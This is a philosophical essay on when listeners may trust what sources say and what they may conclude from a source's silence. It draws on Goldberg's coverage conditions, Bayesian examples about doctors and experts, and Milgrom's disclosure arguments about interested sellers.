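Philosophers disagree similarly about when a listener may believe what someone says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that the listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on what other people have said. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there is reason to doubt it.

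Each camp has trouble with certain cases. Reductionists have to explain why a traveller in a new country seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. They also have to explain how a three-year-old, who has had little chance to check anything, can learn from her parents. Non-reductionists have to explain what is wrong with believing an anonymous blogger just because one has no particular reason not to.

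Some reductionists ask for evidence that people in general tell the truth. Critics answer that nobody could collect this evidence without relying on testimony. A person may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, so they will either come back to Alice or go on forever.

The dispute is about truth, and the relative strength of the two sides changes when the question is relevance. A reductionist can avoid circularity more easily for the relevance of what people say, because any adult has heard thousands of remarks and could often see for herself whether they bore on something she wanted. But she can learn little from these remarks about how often people failed to mention something she needed. To find that out, she would have to learn the missing facts in some other way, usually from somebody else, and relying on somebody else would make her justification circular again.

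Other people's experience of a source is also less useful as evidence that it judges relevance well than as evidence that it is accurate. A new patient has reason to believe a doctor who has diagnosed many others correctly. But a doctor who told a marathon runner everything he needed to know about a drug may still leave out what matters to a woman planning a pregnancy.

Default trust seems easier to justify for the relevance of what people say than for its truth, because mistakes about relevance usually do less harm. Wrongly assuming that a remark is relevant wastes a few seconds, while wrongly assuming that it is true leaves the listener with a false belief. It seems much harder to justify assuming by default that a source has mentioned everything important. Default trust is supposed to last until a reason for doubt appears, and omissions seldom give one. The tourist who hears only "10 euros"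 has no sign that anything is missing. Some non-reductionists require listeners to watch for reasons to doubt, but that won't help him if there is no sign to notice. It therefore seems reasonable to assume by default that a remark is worth hearing, but to ask for evidence before relying on a source to have said all that matters.

### Paglieri and Castelfranchi's reasons

In their 2014 paper, Paglieri and Castelfranchi defend default trust in the relevance of premises, but they deny that such trust is blind. They observe that people who need directions avoid passers-by who are in a hurry or photographing the monuments, and pick someone who is coming home with the shopping. People who choose this way have reasons to think the stranger will be willing to help and familiar with the area. Asking the way also tells the stranger what they want, so the stranger has little to guess about what would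 be relevant.

Paglieri and Castelfranchi distinguish being socially entitled to trust someone from being rationally justified in doing so. Suppose John says at a dinner that he knows his wine and that the 2006 Barolo is sure to be good. It would be rational for Lucy to ask whether he really knows what he is talking about, but it would also be rude. A listener can also be entitled to trust someone without being rationally justified. Someone who offers a premise in support of a conclusion is claiming that it is relevant, so a listener who foolishly believes him, despite good grounds for suspicion, can still complain that he abused her trust.

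Some of the reasons Paglieri and Castelfranchi give for trusting a speaker are epistemic, meaning that they make it more likely that the premise is relevant. The listener can ask whether the speaker knows enough about the link between premise and conclusion, and whether he has a motive to mislead her. She can also consider how much is at stake for him, since that affects how carefully he chose his argument, and whether the two are cooperating or competing. She may be able to judge from her own background knowledge whether the argument is plausible. Any of these considerations can also give her reason to distrust him.

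Their other reasons are pragmatic. Conversation depends on some cooperation, and people would soon stop talking to someone who kept demanding proof of relevance. Trust also saves effort. And the questioning has to stop somewhere, because whatever a speaker says to show that a premise is relevant must itself be relevant, and the listener could challenge that too. Paglieri and Castelfranchi therefore reject a rule proposed by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, that an argument counts as irrelevant until its proponent shows otherwise. They think it is far too demanding for everyday life.

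These pragmatic reasons are good, but they don't make the source's judgement more accurate. They may be enough for Lucy to let John order the wine. A patient deciding about an operation also needs epistemic reasons, because a mistake would harm her far more than asking an awkward question would.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Epistemic reasons are hardest to find when the source is an expert and the listener isn't. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

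Goldman asked how a novice can tell which expert is right. A patient with back pain who sees a surgeon and a physiotherapist may instead want to know which of them is telling her what matters. Credentials help less with this question than with Goldman's, because a medical degree is evidence that the surgeon knows about backs but hardly shows that he can tell what this patient needs to hear.

The agreement of other surgeons is also weaker evidence than it looks. If five of them mention the same three risks, those risks probably matter to most patients, but the surgeons may all have learned the same list in training. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would have agreed with the first even if the first were wrong. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

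Arguments between experts may help novices more in judging what each expert chose to mention than in judging who is right. Goldman doubts that novices can usually assess experts' arguments directly, though they may notice that one expert answers objections better than the other. But suppose the physiotherapist tells the patient that pain like hers often goes away without surgery, which the surgeon never mentioned. She can see at once that this bears on her decision. Even if she doesn't know which of them is right about surgery, she can conclude that the surgeon should have raised it. Both may still have left out something else.

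Evidence about interests also remains useful, since a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation has a reason to leave out the alternatives as well as to exaggerate the benefits. Track records are less useful, because they make it easier to check what a source said than what it left out. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. She can often check a doctor's warnings in the same way, by seeing whether they turned out to matter, but she can't expect to discover by any particular day what the doctor failed to mention.

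### Are people vigilant enough?

People may have good evidence about their sources and still use it poorly. Sperber and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, claiming that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also loosely watch where everyone is going, usually without noticing. Such vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, and it helps make trust safe.

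Some of these mechanisms concern the source. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem to mean well, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. Other mechanisms concern the content. A listener has to recall related beliefs to understand a remark, and if the remark contradicts them, she has to doubt either the speaker or her own beliefs.

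The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants could conclude nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues ran similar experiments with sentences whose falsity could matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants did not automatically accept them.

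If this is right, people spend little effort checking what seems irrelevant to them, so a source that makes a claim seem unimportant may also keep people from questioning it. The mechanisms that Sperber and colleagues describe also protect people mainly against false statements. A listener can compare a remark with what she already believes, but not a fact that nobody has mentioned.

Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks truth or competence. He cites decades of research in which people trying to spot lies were rarely right more than 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Customs officials and police officers, whose jobs presumably depend on this skill, were unreliable too. People also seem to judge competence by appearance. In one study, adults and children who saw only photographs of political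 candidates picked the election winner over 70% of the time, though faces are a poor guide to ability.

Shieber thinks that people in conversation care more about status than about information. His evidence includes two puzzles from Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson: why people keep to the subject, and why strangers make small talk. If people talked to exchange information, they would jump to whatever topic was most valuable, and strangers would begin by telling each other the most important things they knew. If Shieber is right, speakers often choose what to say because of how it will make them look, and the presumption of relevance will often be false.

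His evidence about lies is strong, but it tests only part of the theory. The experiments mostly ask whether people can recognise a lie from how someone looks and sounds, and Sperber and colleagues admit that people are bad at this. Someone who can't read faces may still stop consulting a friend whose tips keep turning out bad. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We*, reviews experimental evidence that people do adjust their trust to a source's competence and benevolence, and check messages against what they already believe. Shieber's first puzzle also has a simple answer in Sperber and Wilson's theory. A remark on the current subject takes less effort to understand, so keeping to the subject can make it more relevant.

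In a 2013 reply to another critic, Kourken Michaelian, Sperber also argued that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. This vigilance should also encourage speakers to be relevant, since people soon stop listening to those who aren't. But it discourages omissions much less, because listeners can't punish a speaker for an omission they never discover.

Shieber's criticism is most convincing on reputation. He quotes Sperber and colleagues' admission that people often accept a reputation they can't assess simply because others accept it.

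### When trust confirms itself

A trusting listener searches harder for the point of a puzzling remark and may take whatever she finds as further proof that the source deserves her trust, so her trust can grow even if the remark had no point.

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber describes an extreme case in which readers, who normally count obscurity as a fault, too often judge an intellectual guru's writing to be profound when they have failed to understand it. In the French translation, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), he mentions seeing this first-hand in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida. The presumption of relevance helps to explain this. A reader who believes that a difficult passage must be worth the effort will expect a great deal from one that takes enormous effort, and if she finds nothing in it, she can blame herself.

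Sperber argues that the effect can escalate among many people. Each reader's admiration gives others a reason to study the guru more patiently, and some of them will come to admire him too. As with the followers in Goldman's example, their agreement is weak evidence of the guru's merit if they would have admired him whatever he wrote, though a newcomer may mistake it for the agreement of many independent judges.

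Some simple arithmetic shows where the reasoning goes wrong. Let t be the reader's initial confidence that a passage has a real point, h the chance that she will find a point if there is one, and f the chance that she will come up with one if there isn't. If she finds something, her confidence should become

P(real point | she finds one) = t × h / (t × h + (1 − t) × f)

Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that a passage has a point. A quick reading would find a point 60% of the time if there is one, and produce an imaginary one 10% of the time if there isn't. If she finds one this way, she should be 86% confident that it is real. If she studied the passage for a week, she would find a point 95% of the time if there is one, but she would also imagine one 80% of the time if there isn't. Finding one after a week should therefore raise her confidence only to 54%. Finding nothing should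 lower it to 20% after a week, compared with 31% after a quick reading. A devoted reader is likely to do the opposite, giving the author great credit for a meaning she finds after a week and blaming herself if she finds none.

So it can be reasonable to search generously for a meaning without giving the source much credit for what you find. The search is worthwhile if the chance of finding something useful, multiplied by its value, outweighs the effort of looking. It takes the traveller little effort to wonder why his friend mentioned John's car. He can also ask her what she meant, or ring John to find out whether the car is available.

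A physics student who struggles with a respected textbook is probably right to blame herself and keep trying, because she can work through the exercises and compare her answers with experiments that don't depend on the author's reputation. Someone struggling with a passage by a guru should ask whether anything similar could show that she has misunderstood it. If she can only ask other admirers, she has little reason to spend another week on the passage.

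## What may be concluded when a source says nothing?

A listener who hears a puzzling remark can at least look for its point. But when a source says nothing about a subject, there may have been nothing to report, or the source may have failed to tell her something relevant. Even a ticket clerk who isn't trying to hide anything might do this.

People still draw conclusions from silence. Bayruns García gives an example in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. Victoria overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She hasn't read a denial, but she doesn't believe the claim because she thinks she would have heard by now if it were true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who analysed this reasoning in *Relying on Others* (2010), calls beliefs that rest on it coverage-supported because they depend on how well the listener's sources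 cover the subject.

### Goldberg's conditions

Goldberg sets five conditions. If they all hold, the inference is reliable enough to give Victoria knowledge, provided that she isn't right by a fluke.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source existence | Somebody is disposed to report on such matters | No newspaper follows the parking disputes in her street |
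| Reliable coverage | That source reliably finds such things out and publishes them | The newspaper has nobody in the region |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to find out and report | The declaration came two minutes ago |
| Silence | The listener has come across no such report | She saw a headline about it this morning |
| Receptivity | She would have come across a report if there had been one | Her internet connection is down |

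The condition about time is easy to overlook. During the BSE epidemic in British cattle, ministers and health officials repeatedly said there was no evidence that beef was unsafe. The public inquiry called this a mantra. The human form of the disease takes years to appear, so early in the epidemic nobody would have had evidence of human cases, however dangerous the beef was.

Reliable coverage is harder to judge, because a source can cover one subject well and another badly. Bayruns García's second example is Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. Jim overhears a co-worker say that the police keep stopping black drivers in his neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He rejects this, partly because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. Jim reasons exactly as Victoria does, and he would probably be right if the subject were baseball, but the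 co-worker is right about the police. Bayruns García argues that racial prejudice makes news organisations less likely to uncover and report such treatment, and that the structure of an unjust society makes any reports less likely to reach people who don't already know.

A source's coverage also has to match the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a paper about testing language models on such inferences, states this formally. Let S(q) be what a question asks about and S(E) what the evidence covers. If the evidence doesn't mention a fact, one may answer "no" only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

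S(q) ⊆ S(E)

so that everything the question asks about lies within what the evidence covers. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". If a menu marks every dish that contains nuts, a diner can conclude that an unmarked dish has none. She can't conclude anything about gluten.

### From missing evidence to evidence that something is false

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, combine the first three of Goldberg's conditions into one and give a formal account of why the inference works. They start from a familiar principle about truth, that it is true that p if and only if p. Their counterpart for evidence is that, for a high proportion of values of p,

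E(p) if and only if p

where E(p) means that the listener has evidence that p because she relies on a particular source. Read from left to right, this means that she can believe what she learns from the source. Read from right to left, it means that if p is true, she will have evidence of it, which is completeness in much the sense that Demolombe gave the word. An inference from silence uses completeness in reverse: if she has no evidence that p, then p is false.

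The same principle applies to the opposite claim, so E(not-p) holds if and only if p is false. Putting the two together gives

not E(p) → not-p → E(not-p)

Where the source's coverage is good enough, lacking the evidence that would justify believing p amounts to having evidence that justifies disbelieving p. Pedersen and Kallestrup recognise that this goes against the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then US Defense Secretary, used it to answer critics of the Iraq war who pointed out that there was no evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was not entitled to use it.

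The principle allows for mistakes, since it needs to hold only for a high proportion of claims. In December 2012, for example, *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who was still alive. But a high proportion can be easy to reach when most of the claims are false. Suppose that only 1 in 100 pairs of drugs interact dangerously, and that a doctor never mentions interactions at all. A patient who concludes from his silence that her two drugs are safe together will be right 99% of the time, but she would be right just as often if she assumed this without consulting him. So a good record of conclusions drawn from silence doesn't show that the silence was informative. To judge that, she needs to know how likely the doctor would have been to speak up if the drugs did interact.

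### How much to conclude from silence

That probability is the source's coverage. Let c be the chance that the source reports p if p is true, f the chance that it reports p if p is false, and π the listener's probability for p before she takes the silence into account. The source says nothing in a fraction 1 − c of the cases where p is true and 1 − f of the cases where it is false. By Bayes' rule,

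P(p | silence) = π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If the source never makes false reports, f is 0 and this simplifies to

P(p | silence) = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc)

Suppose a patient is starting a new drug that has a 10% chance of interacting with something she already takes. Her doctor, who never raises false alarms, doesn't mention an interaction. Among 1,000 patients like her, 100 have an interaction. If the doctor's coverage is 0.9, he warns 90 of them and misses 10. He also says nothing to the 900 who have no interaction, so 10 of the 910 patients who hear nothing, or 1.1%, have an interaction. If his coverage is only 0.3, he warns 30 and misses 70, so 7.2% of the 970 patients who hear nothing have an interaction.

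| Coverage | Probability after silence, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 7.2% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The slogan is therefore wrong as a general rule. Silence is evidence against p whenever the source is more likely to report p if it is true than if it is false, though the evidence may be very weak. False alarms do little to weaken this evidence. If the doctor with coverage of 0.9 also warned 20% of the patients who had no interaction, his silence would still lower the probability of an interaction to 1.4%, although his warnings would be much weaker evidence.

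Coverage matters far more and is easy to overestimate, because several things have to go right. The doctor has to know about the interaction, see that it matters to this patient, and remember to mention it. If he succeeds at each step nine times out of ten, given success at the earlier ones, his coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The probability of a relevant interaction when he says nothing is then 2.9%, more than twice what the patient would calculate if she considered only his knowledge.

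She also can't tell from his silence which kind of doctor she has. The good doctor says nothing to 910 patients in 1,000, and the poor one says nothing to 970. If she initially thought the two equally likely, his silence should raise her probability that she has the poor one only from 50% to 52%. A warning would be much better evidence, since the good doctor warns three times as many patients as the poor one.

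If she can't judge better than 50–50 whether the doctor is good or poor, she should use the average coverage of 0.6, which gives a 4.3% chance of an interaction. Whether this is low enough depends on what she can do about it. Suppose an undetected interaction would do her 100 units of harm, and asking a pharmacist who is sure to spot it would take 3 units of trouble. Asking prevents 1.1 units of harm on average if the doctor is good, which isn't worth the trouble, and 7.2 if he is poor, which is. With average coverage it prevents 4.3, so she should ask. She can still choose wrongly if she knows every number except the doctor's coverage, which patients can seldom measure.

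### Do learners assume that a selection is complete?

*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* summarises experiments by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) in which children played with toys that had several functions that were not obvious from looking at them. When a teacher demonstrated one function, the children played almost exclusively with that one. Children who saw no demonstration were more likely to explore the toy and discover its other functions.

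One would expect this if the children reasoned as Victoria does. A teacher who knows the toy and wants to help would presumably have shown them any other functions, so there probably aren't any. The reasoning is sensible if the teacher's coverage is high. In the experiment it was low, and the children couldn't tell that from watching her.

A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave preschoolers a new toy that could do four things. Instruction led the children to spend more time on the function the teacher was interested in, but it reduced their discovery of the other functions only when it included a demonstration. This fits the idea that children take a demonstration as a selection from what there is to show. An adult who only encourages a child to play with one part of a toy hasn't implied that she has shown everything. Both studies observed how children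 played, so what the children believed about the teacher's selection has to be inferred.

Teachers may be able to prevent the problem with little effort. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* argues that direct verbal teaching tends by default to produce close imitation and little experimentation, but that teachers can weaken this effect by making their intentions clear. A teacher could say, "This is one thing it does, and I haven't tried the rest." That would tell the children how much she has covered, which they need to know before they can conclude anything from what she leaves out.

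### Silence inside an epistemic bubble

Adults often have many sources, and one may mention what another misses, unless they all miss the same things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a factory in someone's town is about to close and, if it is, each of her ten friends has a 30% chance of hearing about it and telling her. If their chances are independent and none of them has mentioned it, she can lower the probability to 0.3%. But if all ten depend on the same newspaper, so that either all of them would have told her or none would, it falls only to 7.2%, the same as if she had just one friend who said nothing.

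In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out other relevant voices, perhaps by accident. People can create one by choosing friends who share their interests. In an echo chamber, members actively exclude and discredit outside voices. Someone in a bubble may have honest, well-meaning sources and still hear nothing about large subjects. She is also likely to overestimate how much her sources cover, because she doesn't hear about what they miss.

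Nguyen argues that exposure to evidence can shatter a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders. The claim about bubbles looks too hopeful if people in them reason from silence. Suppose Jim initially gives a claim a probability of 10%, and hearing it from his co-worker would by itself raise that to 50%. But the newspaper has never reported anything of the kind. If Jim takes its coverage of the subject to be 0.9, its silence brings him down to 9.1%, slightly below where he started. If he knew that the coverage was 0.3, he would end up at 41%. Trusting the newspaper too much can therefore lead Jim to dismiss what his co-worker says, even if he doesn't distrust him.

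His reasoning resembles a puzzle about dogmatism that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading. So a person who knows p can deduce that any evidence against it would mislead her, and she seems entitled to ignore such evidence before seeing it. This can't be right, since people should be willing to change their minds even about things they know. Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can take knowledge away. After hearing a strong argument against p, the person may no longer know p, and then she can't deduce that the argument is misleading. Sharon and Spectre argue in *Dogmatism Repuzzled* that the various versions of this standard solution deal with only a limited part of the puzzle.

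Harman's answer helps with Jim. His co-worker's remark is evidence about the police and also some evidence that the newspaper misses such stories. Jim goes wrong if he treats his estimate of the newspaper's coverage as fixed and uses it to dismiss reports that ought to make him doubt it. But the answer is less useful to someone who hasn't yet heard anything from other sources. She has no new evidence, and she sees no reason to look for any because she thinks she would have heard.

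Reasoning from silence isn't always dogmatic. Victoria would be foolish to spend her afternoon checking whether there is a war with Canada. *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* (Hundleby, 2021) treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of Douglas Walton's view that people may close a question by arguing it out. It is an extreme case because the listener closes the question with hardly any discussion. This saves time when coverage is good, but the listener loses a chance to find out if it is poor. If Jim had asked why the *Free Press* hadn't written about the police stops, his co-worker might have told him who had tried to report them and what had happened.

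### When irrelevant news crowds out the rest

Reports can fail to reach people even if nobody has left out a relevant source. Members of a town or profession publicly discuss the news they need as members of that group, but other topics can take up so much of the discussion that this news gets little attention. Some philosophers call this relevance-based resistance to evidence and argue that certain features of online discussion make it much more likely.

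People can miss important news even when it has been published and everything they read is true. Suppose a local website publishes a hundred items a day, one of which is about contamination in the water supply, and a resident reads twenty of them at random. She has only a 20% chance of seeing that item. In Goldberg's terms, the site's coverage may be reliable, but the resident doesn't meet the receptivity condition. If she initially thought there was a 10% chance that something was wrong with the water, not having read about it should lower her estimate only to 8.2%. But because she reads a lot of news, she may well feel that she would have heard. Adding more true but irrelevant items can make her feel better informed even though she becomes less likely to see what she needs.

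### Do experts have to answer every objection?

Laypeople also reason from silence when they come across an objection to what experts believe and can't judge it themselves. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, defends this practice against Hrishikesh Joshi. Joshi builds on Ava Thomas Wright's argument that laypeople can trust scientists only if they are assured that scientists can answer every objection that might undermine their claims. Since laypeople can't tell which objections those are, Wright concludes that nobody should censor even bad ones. Joshi goes further and argues that experts must actually answer the objections in public. He applies this to experts too, who know only a small part of their own field at first hand and have to trust colleagues for the rest.

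Levy first replies that public answers wouldn't help. If laypeople can't tell a good objection from a bad one, they can't tell a good answer from clever obfuscation either. This is a strong reply to the claim that all lay knowledge depends on seeing such answers, but it goes a little too far. As Goldman allowed, a novice may notice that one expert deals with objections better than another. An answer also shows that the experts have heard of the objection, which can't be concluded from their silence.

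Levy then argues that laypeople don't need to see the answers. They can rely on an analogue of Goldberg's reasoning: if that were a good objection, experts would have dealt with it by now. A layperson may use this if she is justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, experts would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change their minds, it would have changed them.
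3. If it had changed their minds, she would have heard.

The first two are about experts, and Levy says that anyone who is justified in thinking the experts reliable is justified in believing both. The third depends on how news travels, and Levy admits that it often fails. Suppose a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, rather than by between 2.5 and 4, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had estimated. A viewer couldn't dismiss this because she hadn't already heard it, since no newspaper would report such a small revision. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. But she could dismiss a claim that climate scientists had abandoned the main outlines of their view, because she would have heard about that.

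This seems right about climate science, where many scientists look for errors and many journalists would report a reversal. It is less convincing as a general defence of trust in experts, because Levy derives the first two beliefs from the assumption that laypeople are justified in thinking the experts reliable, and a sceptic would ask what justifies that. He concedes that someone who dismisses bad objections to good science may be unable to tell, from the inside, that she isn't dismissing good objections to bad science. He thinks we have to live with this and points to indirect evidence that science in general is reliable, but such evidence is weaker for any particular field. If each of the three beliefs holds only two times in three, a layperson would hear about a good objection in the news about 30% of the time, no better than the poor doctor's coverage.

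Silence is also weak evidence against a claim if the source has not had enough time to assess and report it. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes many stomach ulcers, but treating ulcers with antibiotics took roughly a decade to become standard advice. A patient who dismissed the idea in 1985, reasoning that her doctors would already have accepted it if it were true, would have been wrong.

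Levy says that coverage protects laypeople's beliefs where it really matters, by which he means the broad claims that guide public policy and the decisions laypeople base on them. But what matters most to a particular person may interest hardly anyone else. If experts change their minds about whether a rarely used drug is safe in pregnancy, perhaps no newspaper will mention it. A woman who takes the drug and is planning a pregnancy can't infer from hearing nothing that expert opinion hasn't changed, unless she has a doctor who would learn of the change and think to tell her.

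## What changes when the source gains from what we overlook?

A doctor gains nothing by forgetting to mention a drug interaction, so his patients can treat his omissions as accidents. But a car dealer who doesn't mention the clutch may be keeping quiet because it is worn. He may report nearly everything that helps him make a sale and almost nothing that would prevent one. A buyer who notices how much he volunteers, and assumes he is equally thorough about everything, will be most mistaken about the facts that would stop her from buying, which are the ones she most needs.

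### Misleading someone with the truth

A source that gains from what we overlook can mislead us without lying. *All the truth?* considers testimony from the position of someone who has to establish the facts in a criminal investigation or trial. Vorms argues that true and honest testimony can lead such a person into error in many ways, because it is easy to misunderstand how a statement is relevant. A witness who wants to deceive can use any of these ways too.

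Suppose a burglary took place at nine in the evening, and a detective wants to know whether Paul was at home. His neighbour tells her the lights in Paul's house were on all evening, which is true. The detective thinks there is a 90% chance the lights would be on if Paul was in and a 20% chance if he was out. On those assumptions, if she was 50% confident he was at home before hearing this, she should now be 82% confident. But the neighbour knows that Paul's lights are on a timer. They would have been on either way, so they are no evidence of where Paul was, and her confidence should still be 50%.

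The neighbour may have forgotten about the timer, or he may be protecting Paul. He says the same true thing in both cases, so checking whether it is true would not tell them apart. Paglieri and Castelfranchi would call the first case a failure of understanding, because the neighbour wrongly thinks the lights are relevant, and the second a failure of pertinence, because he presents a fact as relevant while knowing that it isn't.

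The detective can also miss the importance of something she hears. Between complaints about the weather and the parking, the neighbour might mention that Paul has taken up cycling. If she hasn't yet learned that the burglar left on a bicycle, she will probably take this for small talk. An honest neighbour might mention it this way because he doesn't know about the bicycle either. A dishonest neighbour who does know can hide it among the complaints and later point out that he told her.

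A deceiver can also exploit the presumption of relevance. If the neighbour volunteers that Paul's brother was short of money last month, the detective will wonder why he brought it up. She may come to suspect the brother, although the neighbour never accused him.

A source can mislead by choosing which facts to pass on, even when the listener understands exactly how each one is relevant. Suppose a builder has had ten customers who would rate his work between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If he gives the three happiest as references, their ratings will average about 82, compared with about 50 for all ten.

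A homeowner can correct for this if she knows she is hearing from the best three of ten customers. If the three scores are 91, 82 and 73, the other seven must be below 73 and probably average about 36, which gives roughly 50 overall. But if she doesn't know how many customers he has had, she can't make the correction from the references alone.

### Burying what matters

A source can also hide a fact by reporting it among many others. This is the malicious kind of over-answering that Paglieri and Castelfranchi thought rare. Suppose a lawyer asks a car company for its documents about a faulty brake, and the company sends 100,000 pages, including all ten that matter. Researchers who study search engines would say that the company's recall, the share of relevant pages that it sent, is 100%, but its precision, the share of the pages sent that are relevant, is one in ten thousand. At 50 pages an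 hour, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The company can keep the lawyer from learning a fact just as well by burying it as by withholding it. Burying it is also harder to complain about, because the company can truthfully say it disclosed everything. The lawyer's best reply is that the company could easily have pointed out the ten pages. If she knows it could have, she has reason to treat the pile of documents like a refusal to answer.

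A reader can't always know whether a source is trying to gain from what she overlooks. A drug company that lists sixty side effects in a leaflet may be hiding the serious one among the trivial ones, or it may be afraid of being sued for leaving one out. Either way, a patient who can't tell headaches from early signs of liver damage may miss the serious one.

### Why a sceptical listener can make a source reveal everything

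In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published arguments that an interested source will sometimes disclose even information that hurts it. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman whose commission rises with the amount a buyer orders. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising.

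Suppose each seller of a used car has a single piece of data, a mechanic's report that scores the car's quality between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. A buyer will pay more the better she expects the car to be.

1. If no seller shows his report, the buyer expects a quality of 0.5. Every seller whose car scores above 0.5 would then do better by showing his report.
2. Once those sellers show theirs, the cars without a visible report all score below 0.5 and average 0.25. Sellers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by showing theirs too.
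3. The remaining cars average 0.125, so more sellers come forward, and the average halves again.

This continues until only a seller with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. The buyer can also assume from the start that a seller who hides his report has the worst possible car, and then every seller with a better one will want to show his report. Milgrom calls this strategy "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response to it is full disclosure.

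The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The seller can't forge the report or lie about the score.
- The buyer knows that he has a report, so she can tell when he is withholding it.
- It costs him nothing to show the report, and it costs her nothing to read it.
- She knows what he wants her to believe, and both of them know which scores are good news.
- She draws the sceptical conclusion, and he expects her to.

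A company that buries ten pages among 100,000 exploits the third assumption, since it makes the reading laborious. The fourth assumption holds for a score, because any buyer would prefer a higher one. A higher score is more favourable news in Milgrom's sense, meaning that it would make a listener more optimistic about the product whatever she believed before, unless she was already certain. But many facts about a car are good news for one buyer and bad news for another. A buyer with a caravan would welcome a tow bar, while another may take it as a sign that the engine has been worked hard. A buyer who hears nothing about such things doesn't know what assuming the worst would mean.

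The second assumption causes the most trouble when the source is judging relevance. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a listener may be able to get all the relevant information from a single interested source if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the source's preferences. But people often consult a source because they don't know what the relevant variables are. A buyer who has never heard of a timing belt won't notice that the dealer hasn't said when he last replaced it, so the omission won't make her suspicious. The disclosure argument therefore offers much less protection to someone who relies on the source to tell her what matters than to someone who already knows what to ask.

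### When the source may have nothing to report

Even a buyer who knows what to ask for may not learn what the seller knows. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that full disclosure fails if the listener can't tell whether the source has any information. A seller can prove he has a mechanic's report by showing it, but he can't easily prove he doesn't have one. A seller with a bad report can therefore withhold it and look the same to the buyer as one who never had his car inspected.

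Suppose half of the sellers have a report, and whether a car has one is unrelated to its quality. Let s be the quality that the buyer expects when she sees no report. A seller with a score above s will show it, and one with a score below s will keep quiet. So the buyer sees no report in two situations:

- The seller has no report. This happens half the time, and these cars average 0.5.
- The seller has a report with a score below s. This happens with probability ½ × s, and these cars average s/2.

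If the buyer is right about the cars without a visible report, s must equal the average quality of the two groups together:

s = (½ × ½ + ½ × s × s/2) / (½ + ½ × s)

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

s² + 2s − 1 = 0

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is s = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. This number is both the score below which sellers keep quiet and the quality that the buyer should expect when they do.

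We can check this with 1,000 sellers. Of the 500 with a report, about 207 have scores below 0.414 and hide them, and their cars average 0.207. The other 500 have no report, and their cars average 0.5. Together, the 707 cars offered without a report average 0.414.

A buyer who ignores that sellers choose what to show will assume that a car with no report scores 0.5, the average for all cars. Sellers who expect this will hide every score below 0.5. The buyer then sees no report for 500 uninspected cars, which average 0.5, and for 250 cars whose sellers hid bad reports, which average 0.25. Together these 750 cars average 0.417, so she overestimates them by 0.083 on average.

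The average quality of the cars without a visible report can't fall below 0.414, whichever reports the sellers hide. So a sceptical buyer who assumes 0.414 won't overestimate these cars on average, even if she is wrong about how the sellers behave.

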